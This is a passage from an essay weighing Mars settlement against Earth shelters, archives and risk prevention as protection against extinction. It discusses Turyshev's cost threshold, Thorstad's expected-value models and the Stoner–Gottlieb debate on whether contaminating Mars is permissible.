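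Biosphere 2 also shows why it helps to make mistakes on Earth. Over 16 months its oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to 14.5%, until the crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing simple arithmetic. Staff outside saved the experiment by pumping in oxygen. Its trees grew too weak to hold themselves up because there was no wind to strengthen them, which apparently nobody had foreseen. Settlers on Mars would have to solve such problems with whatever they had on hand. William Dempster, Biosphere 2's chief engineer, told Nick D and Rob S that a habitat that also had to provide its own energy and outside conditions would be "orders of magnitude more challenging".

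The advocate of space colonies conceded that people should build shelters on Earth first. This seems right even for someone whose main goal is to settle Mars, since a settlement there would need the same sealed systems as the shelters.

The advocate of shelters then also conceded, without reservation, that a colony would be much harder to abandon than a shelter on Earth. A government could close a shelter whenever it lost interest, but bringing home even a modest number of colonists would cost billions of dollars over several years.

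Being hard to leave protects a space colony only after it becomes independent. Until then, legislators who could not afford to bring the colonists home could still stop paying for cargo ships, and the colony would die. Governments also sometimes maintain shelters for decades. Switzerland has required them since the 1960s and has places for roughly its whole population. The United States kept a secret bunker for Congress ready for 30 years, and gave it up after a newspaper revealed it in 1992.

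### Would a shelter be ready when disaster came?

John Schilling, a commenter on the essay, argues that a shelter would need strict rules to achieve the isolation that Mars would get from long journeys and rare launch dates. If residents came and went freely until the day of the disaster, some might already be infected when the doors closed. This is a good objection to Nick D and Rob S's plan, in which the shelter also serves as a technology centre and residents rotate through it in safe times.

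Staggering the dates when shelters change residents could solve much of the problem. Suppose four shelters each changed residents every two years, with a different shelter doing so every six months. A disease that spread unnoticed for just under six months could enter at most one of them with the newcomers. The other three would have closed before it appeared and would be safe unless supplies carried it in. But someone would have to enforce the rules through decades in which nothing happened. Mars would need much less enforcement because the orbits of the planets limit when ships can practically make the trip.

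Other commenters worry that people would break into shelters. In a slow disaster, a well-known shelter might attract a starving crowd or a head of state with soldiers. Secrecy would help, but a secret shelter could hardly also be a technology centre. A remote island is harder to storm, and nobody could reach Mars without a rocket.

People in a settlement would also get practice at maintaining it, because they would run the air plant and mend the pumps every day. They would discover faults that might go unnoticed for years in an empty bunker. Permanent residents of a shelter would get much of the same practice unless outside staff rescued them whenever something broke, but it might be hard to persuade anyone to stay.

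### Libraries on the Moon and Mars

In the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*, Musk proposed keeping copies of human knowledge off Earth. Tablet Studios released the interview, hosted by Liel Leibovitz, on 1 December 2026, according to The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says there is a 'good chance' humans are created in* (2026). Tribuna's *Elon Musk propone resguardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) reports that he suggested engraving information with lasers on stone or another tough material, which could last for millennia without electricity. But InternetUA reports that he has not explained what the archive would use. The proposal has no launch date, budget or assigned SpaceX mission.

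An archive would help only if people survived a collapse but forgot how to rebuild. It could therefore lower the risk of permanent stagnation, but it would do almost nothing about extinction, because it would not prevent a disaster or keep anyone alive through one.

Musk's example is Rome, whose engineering skills western Europe lost for centuries. But monks kept copying Vitruvius's Roman manual on architecture, which explains how to build aqueducts. People mainly lacked the money and organization to build them. Survivors of a modern collapse might have the instructions for a chip factory but be unable to follow them.

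Survivors could reach an archive on Earth far more easily than one on the Moon. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway built in an Arctic mountainside for about $9 million, keeps spare copies of the world's crop seeds. In 2015 scientists withdrew some to replace a collection in Aleppo that they could no longer use because of the Syrian war. Meltwater later ran into the vault's entrance tunnel but did not reach the seeds. An archive on the Moon would be safe from meltwater and looters, but nobody could have retrieved the replacement seeds from there. It would be most useful to people already living on the Moon, who could read it and perhaps radio its contents to Earth if anyone here still had a receiver.

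### When would a settlement be worth the extra cost?

Turyshev gives a rule for choosing between a settlement and an alternative on Earth, which could be a shelter or a way of preventing the disaster. Let p be the chance of a disaster that would otherwise kill everyone, q the chance that the settlement would save humanity from it, and e the chance that the alternative would. V is the value of avoiding extinction, measured in the same units as the cost. Leaving aside other benefits such as science, the settlement is the better choice only if

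V × p × (q − e) > extra cost of the settlement.

Dividing both sides by V × (q − e) gives the smallest risk that would justify a settlement. In Turyshev's example, the extra cost is a thousandth of V and the alternative works half the time. A settlement that is 90% reliable is then worth the extra cost only if the risk is above 0.001 / (0.9 − 0.5), or 0.25%. If the settlement is 60% reliable, the risk must be above 0.001 / (0.6 − 0.5), or 1%.

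If the settlement is no more reliable than the shelter, protection cannot justify the settlement's extra cost, however high the risk. Suppose each would save humanity from half of all such disasters. If those disasters became ten times as likely, both would become ten times as valuable, but the shelter would still provide the same protection as the settlement for less money.

The 90% figure applies only to a settlement that is already independent. If the settlement took 30 years to build, it would prevent only 63% of a risk spread evenly over a century. Compared with a shelter that was ready now and worked half the time, it would be worth its extra cost only if the risk over the century exceeded 0.77%. If the settlement took 70 years, it would prevent 27% of the risk, and the shelter would protect people better over that century regardless of cost.

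The result also depends on whose forecast one uses. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% from all causes and 0.38% from AI. If neither a settlement nor a shelter would help against AI, the relevant risk is about 0.6%. That is above the 0.25% needed to justify a settlement that is already finished and 90% reliable, but below the 0.77% needed to justify one that takes 30 years to build. The tournament's experts put the total risk at 6%, and the AI experts put the risk from AI at 3%. That leaves about 3% for everything else, which is enough to justify either settlement.

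All these thresholds depend on the thousandth, which Turyshev chose as an example. For someone who valued humanity's survival ten times as much, they would be a tenth as high. But that person should also consider what else the money could buy. If shelters each worked half the time and failed for unrelated reasons, four of them would save humanity 94% of the time. But if one disaster in five would defeat every shelter on Earth, no number of shelters could save humanity more than 80% of the time. A settlement might then be worth adding if it could survive those disasters.

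Prevention would also save the people on Earth, which this comparison leaves out unless one counts it among the other benefits. Deflecting an asteroid would protect everyone, whereas a settlement would save the species but hardly any of the people on Earth. Suppose the lives of everyone now on Earth matter as much as the whole future of humanity. Prevention that worked half the time would then be worth slightly more than a settlement that worked 90% of the time, even if they cost the same.

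## Does a high risk of extinction strengthen the case for spreading out?

Most advocates of settlement assume that a high risk of extinction strengthens their case, since a backup seems more valuable when the original is more likely to fail. In an exchange printed in Do the Math's *Space Case* (2025), one advocate describes settlement as the surest protection against nearly every existential risk, and eventually "the ONLY mitigation".

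Thorstad argues that people who think the risk of extinction is very high often have less reason to reduce it. If humanity is likely to die out soon anyway, surviving one disaster gives it only a little more time.

### What one century's safety is worth

Thorstad starts with a model developed by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

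v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut the risk in this century alone by a fraction f. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth this century plus everything expected after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The cut is therefore worth

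fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk of extinction by 10% doesn't depend on how high the risk is. The cut is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 0.1% to 0.09%. The cut from 20% is 200 times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth only 1/200 as much.

The comparison is even less favorable to the pessimist if the cuts are equal in percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

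These values are small only compared with the enormous futures some philosophers imagine. At today's population, a century contains about 820 billion years of human life. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad reasonably says that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. But cutting it by 1% would be worth about 8 billion years of life. If a settlement achieved that for $10 trillion, Elon Musk's highest estimate for transporting a self-sustaining city, each year of life would cost about $1,200. That would be a good price, but a settlement is unlikely to be ready in time to cut this century's risk by much, and protection on Earth might cost less.

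A settlement could also reduce the risk in every later century. If people could cut the risk by a fraction f in all centuries, starting now, the gain would be

(v/r) × f/(1 − f).

Protection that permanently removes a fixed share of the danger is again worth less to a pessimist. At a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth 0.56v and a 90% cut is worth 45v. At a risk of 0.1%, the same cuts are worth 111v and 9,000v.

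Supposing that settlers would make later centuries more valuable doesn't help the pessimist either. If humanity spread in all directions at a steady speed, the value of a century might grow with the cube of time. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad calculates that a 10% cut in this century's risk would then be worth about 60v if the risk is 20%, and over 70 million v if it is 0.2%. He doubts such growth is realistic, because demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to begin soon.

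### If the danger is temporary

High risk and a valuable future can go together if the danger ends. Suppose the risk is r for N dangerous centuries and then falls to a for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − a)/a.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The rest is the gain from a better chance of reaching the safe period, and it can be very large. Thorstad works out the value of a 10% cut when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

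| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(A sentence in both versions of the paper gives 160v for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%. The formula and the table give 16v.)

How long the danger lasts matters as much as what follows it. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first person should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend if a long and happy life is likely to follow. The second person has about a 4 in 10³⁶ chance of surviving the year, so it makes more sense for them to spend the money on enjoying the time they have left.

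### Could settlement end the danger?

Pessimists mostly blame new technology for the danger, and future technology will probably be more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and argues that even uniting every country would make survival at most twenty times as important to a government that now represents 5% of humanity. This is a loose test, because a twentyfold rise in concern could lower the risk by much more or much less than twentyfold.

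Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic reason. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists blame technology. He also objects that the model assumes people will spend the right amount on safety. Governments have a motive to spend too little, because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

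Settlement is the remaining candidate that Thorstad examines, and it would have to do a great deal. Lowering the risk from 20% to 0.1% means removing 99.5% of it. If a settlement changed the risk from r to a after N dangerous centuries, it would add

(1 − r)^N × [v(1 − a)/a − v(1 − r)/r],

which is humanity's chance of lasting that long multiplied by the improvement in its prospects. If the settlement takes two centuries, the formula gives these values:

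| Risk per century without a settlement | Settlement halves the risk | Settlement lowers it to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2v | 637v |
| 5% | 18v | 884v |
| 1% | 98v | 882v |
| 0.2% | 498v | 498v |

Whether a high risk of extinction strengthens the case therefore depends on how much a settlement can reduce that risk. If it can only halve the risk, it is worth about 30 times as much to someone who puts the risk at 1% as to someone who puts it at 20%. If it can bring any level of risk down to 0.1%, it is worth most when the risk is moderate, because at 0.2% there is little risk to remove, and at 20% humanity has a 36% chance of dying out before the settlement is ready.

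A settlement in the solar system would probably remove only a modest share of the risk, because it would protect people poorly against AI. Suppose Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to every century, which he does not expect. If after two centuries a settlement removed all the risk from nature, climate change and nuclear war, and half the risk from engineered pandemics, it would add only about half of v. Settlements around other stars might do far better, but at a 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of lasting the next two thousand years.

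### Replies to Thorstad

Rendall objects that Thorstad sets AI aside. Thorstad acknowledges in a note that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but says the questions this raises are too difficult to settle in one paper. Rendall thinks the omission puts "a big asterisk" on Thorstad's argument. Rendall has a good point, because AI is the danger that worries many pessimists most, and it might also be the quickest way to end the time of perils.

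But this reply supports work on AI more than it supports settlement. A well-controlled AI could make humanity safe whether or not anyone lived on Mars, and a town on Mars would probably not last long if a hostile AI took over.

Another reply is that nobody can be sure the danger will last. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the risk falls to one in a billion per century after two centuries. If that happened, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk would be worth about 16 million v. Multiplied by the one in a million chance, that is still 16v, far more than the 0.1v in the simple model.

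In an online discussion, Thorstad accepts that even such a small chance of lasting safety can make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. He presents his argument as one of several that each lower the estimate by orders of magnitude, not as a refutation by itself. This concession weakens the claim that pessimists must give up on the distant future. But the value then depends on an outcome that almost certainly won't happen, which invites the Pascal's mugging objection. The same reasoning also applies to every route to lasting safety, so settlement would still have to offer a better chance for the money than the others.

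Thorstad's models also keep the later risk constant, but it might keep falling as people founded more settlements. If the risk began at 20% and halved every century, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never dying out. A commenter on Rendall's essay thinks that settlements would give longer-lasting protection than political institutions or bunkers, because a larger and more scattered population is harder to kill. That is true of disasters that strike settlements separately, but a 0.1% risk per century of a disaster that destroys them all would still limit the value of the future to 999v.

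Rendall also objects that Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. A conqueror might leave people alive in misery, and preventing that could be worth more than Thorstad's model implies. Thorstad thinks that many natural ways of including such outcomes would not strengthen the case for reducing the risk. But he does not work through them, and someone who thinks a miserable future is worse than extinction would reasonably want to see the calculation.

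### If only people alive today count

Thorstad's result depends on counting people who do not yet exist. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that nobody loses by never being born. On this view, extinction is bad because it harms people already alive, or perhaps because it defeats the hopes of earlier generations.

High risk then does strengthen the case for prevention, because the length of the future no longer cancels out the difference between high and low risk. If a disaster killed all 8.2 billion people alive today, cutting a 20% chance of it by a tenth would save 164 million lives on average, while cutting a 0.1% chance by a tenth would save 820,000.

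But a settlement would do almost nothing for people alive today. A city of a million would hold about one person in 8,200, and most people now living will probably die before anyone can build it. Gottlieb argues that the interests of people alive today might still give strong reasons to reduce existential risk. That argument supports safer laboratories and fewer warheads far better than it supports a settlement that most of them probably wouldn't live to use.

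Gottlieb prefers a less strict view, on which creating happy people has some value, but less than helping people who already exist. Even a small value per person can be decisive if there are enough future people. He uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ future people, based on a 1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years with 10 billion people per century. If each counted for a thousandth as much as someone alive today, together they would still outweigh the present population more than a hundred times over.

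Thorstad's challenge applies to that 1%. A constant extinction risk would have to be about 1 in 2 million per century for humanity to have a 1% chance of lasting that long. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future people falls to about 40 billion. If each counted a thousandth as much as a person alive today, together they would matter as much as 40 million people today, or about 0.5% of the current population.

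### Is there a duty to settle Mars?

People don't necessarily have a duty to carry out a project, even a very valuable one. If the expected future is long, a moral theory that requires people to do the most good may require great sacrifices for later generations. Thorstad notes that a high, lasting risk of extinction would make such theories less demanding, because those generations would be less likely to exist and benefit.

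The philosopher Ian Stoner argues in *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017) that settling the planet would be wrong. He relies on a principle of scientific conservation, which permits destructive study of an object only if the study does not threaten what is valuable about it and no gentler method would be adequate. Stoner thinks most people already accept something like this principle, and he points to the outrage that followed when a graduate student in Nevada felled a bristlecone pine in 1964 to recover a stuck drill. The tree turned out to have 4,844 rings, making it the oldest living organism then known.

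Colonists would carry bacteria and fungi wherever they went. Spores of one common soil fungus survived nearly two years outside the International Space Station. If such organisms spread on Mars, scientists might never learn whether the planet had life of its own. Robots are easier to clean, and crews in orbit around Mars could control them without the long radio delay from Earth. A colony would therefore fail both parts of the principle.

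Stoner adds that visitors to a wilderness should leave no effects that last much longer than natural processes take to erase them. It would be wrong, for example, to smash the crystals in a remote cave even if nobody ever found out.

More important values can override both principles, so Stoner also has to answer the argument that humanity needs a backup. He says that settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them, and that a colony would help only against disasters from outside, such as asteroids. He argues that people could guard against those better by finding and deflecting asteroids and by storing seeds, knowledge and energy.

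Joseph Gottlieb replied in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019). He grants Stoner's principle and accepts that a colony would violate it, but thinks human survival matters more. He imagines archaeologists finding a new pyramid near Giza that contains a substance offering the best chance of curing cancer, which they can reach only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks they may destroy it, even if success is unlikely. He argues that if saving many lives can justify destroying a pyramid, saving the whole species can justify contaminating Mars.

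He then changes the story so that the pyramid holds only one ingredient of the cure. This resembles using Mars as a stepping stone to a safer home, perhaps as a source of rocket fuel. He also points out that a nuclear war on Earth would not necessarily break out on Mars too.

Gottlieb is right that Stoner makes the list of dangers too short. But the pyramid story depends on the cure having no better source. If a laboratory could make an equally promising drug for less money, nobody would think it right to destroy the pyramid. Gottlieb doubts that measures on Earth could protect against as many dangers as a colony could. That doubt is reasonable for asteroid defences, which stop only asteroids, but weaker for a combination of shelters, treaties and health agencies.

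Stoner's argument also doesn't rule out other kinds of settlement. A large space station would not contaminate a planet, though Gottlieb thinks it would have little room and would probably need supplies from Earth.

If Gottlieb's reply succeeds, it shows only that settling Mars is permissible. He also sketches an argument that it is a duty:

1. People have an obligation to ensure humanity's long-term survival.
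2. If so, they must carry out the feasible projects that make survival most likely.
3. Colonizing Mars is one of those projects.
4. Therefore people have an obligation to colonize Mars.

Gottlieb says that anyone who wants to establish this duty still has to do at least four things, beginning with properly defending the obligation in step 1. This is difficult because a project as large as settling space would change who is born, which makes it hard to name anyone whom people would wrong by not attempting it.

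Stoner (2024) argues in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* that no such obligation exists. He tells the story of Bea, an explorer stranded on a planet full of life. Her brain waves are slowly killing the planet's creatures, including gentle, intelligent animals that have befriended her, and she chooses to die so that they can recover. Stoner thinks that she chooses rightly and that humanity is in much the same position on Earth, since people have driven other species to extinction almost everywhere they have gone. Unlike Bea, people would not have to die early, because they could stop having children instead.

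The obvious objection is that people could learn to live less destructively. Stoner answers that they must then change or die out, and that promising to improve doesn't entitle them to carry on as they are. But if changing would be enough, humanity has no duty to disappear. The story is also an odd argument against leaving Earth, because Bea could have saved the animals without dying if she could have moved to a lifeless moon, and Mars may well be lifeless.

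Gottlieb says that even if people have a duty to preserve humanity, advocates of a space colony must compare its costs and benefits with those of other projects, such as reducing nuclear arsenals and limiting climate change. They must also show that no conflicting obligation outweighs the duty. His later work adds that settlement might not take money from those other projects, because it inspires people and could attract its own funding.

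Gottlieb argues against waiting for a particular threat to appear, comparing this to buying health insurance only when death is near. An asteroid found ten years before impact would leave too little time to build a colony. But health insurance can start paying soon after someone buys it, whereas a settlement would protect nobody until it could survive without Earth. People who expect most of the danger within a few decades would therefore have to meet any duty to prevent extinction mainly by other means. If the risk is only 0.1% per century, waiting 50 years adds about a 0.05% chance of extinction, and scientists could use the time to search Mars for life before settlers arrived.
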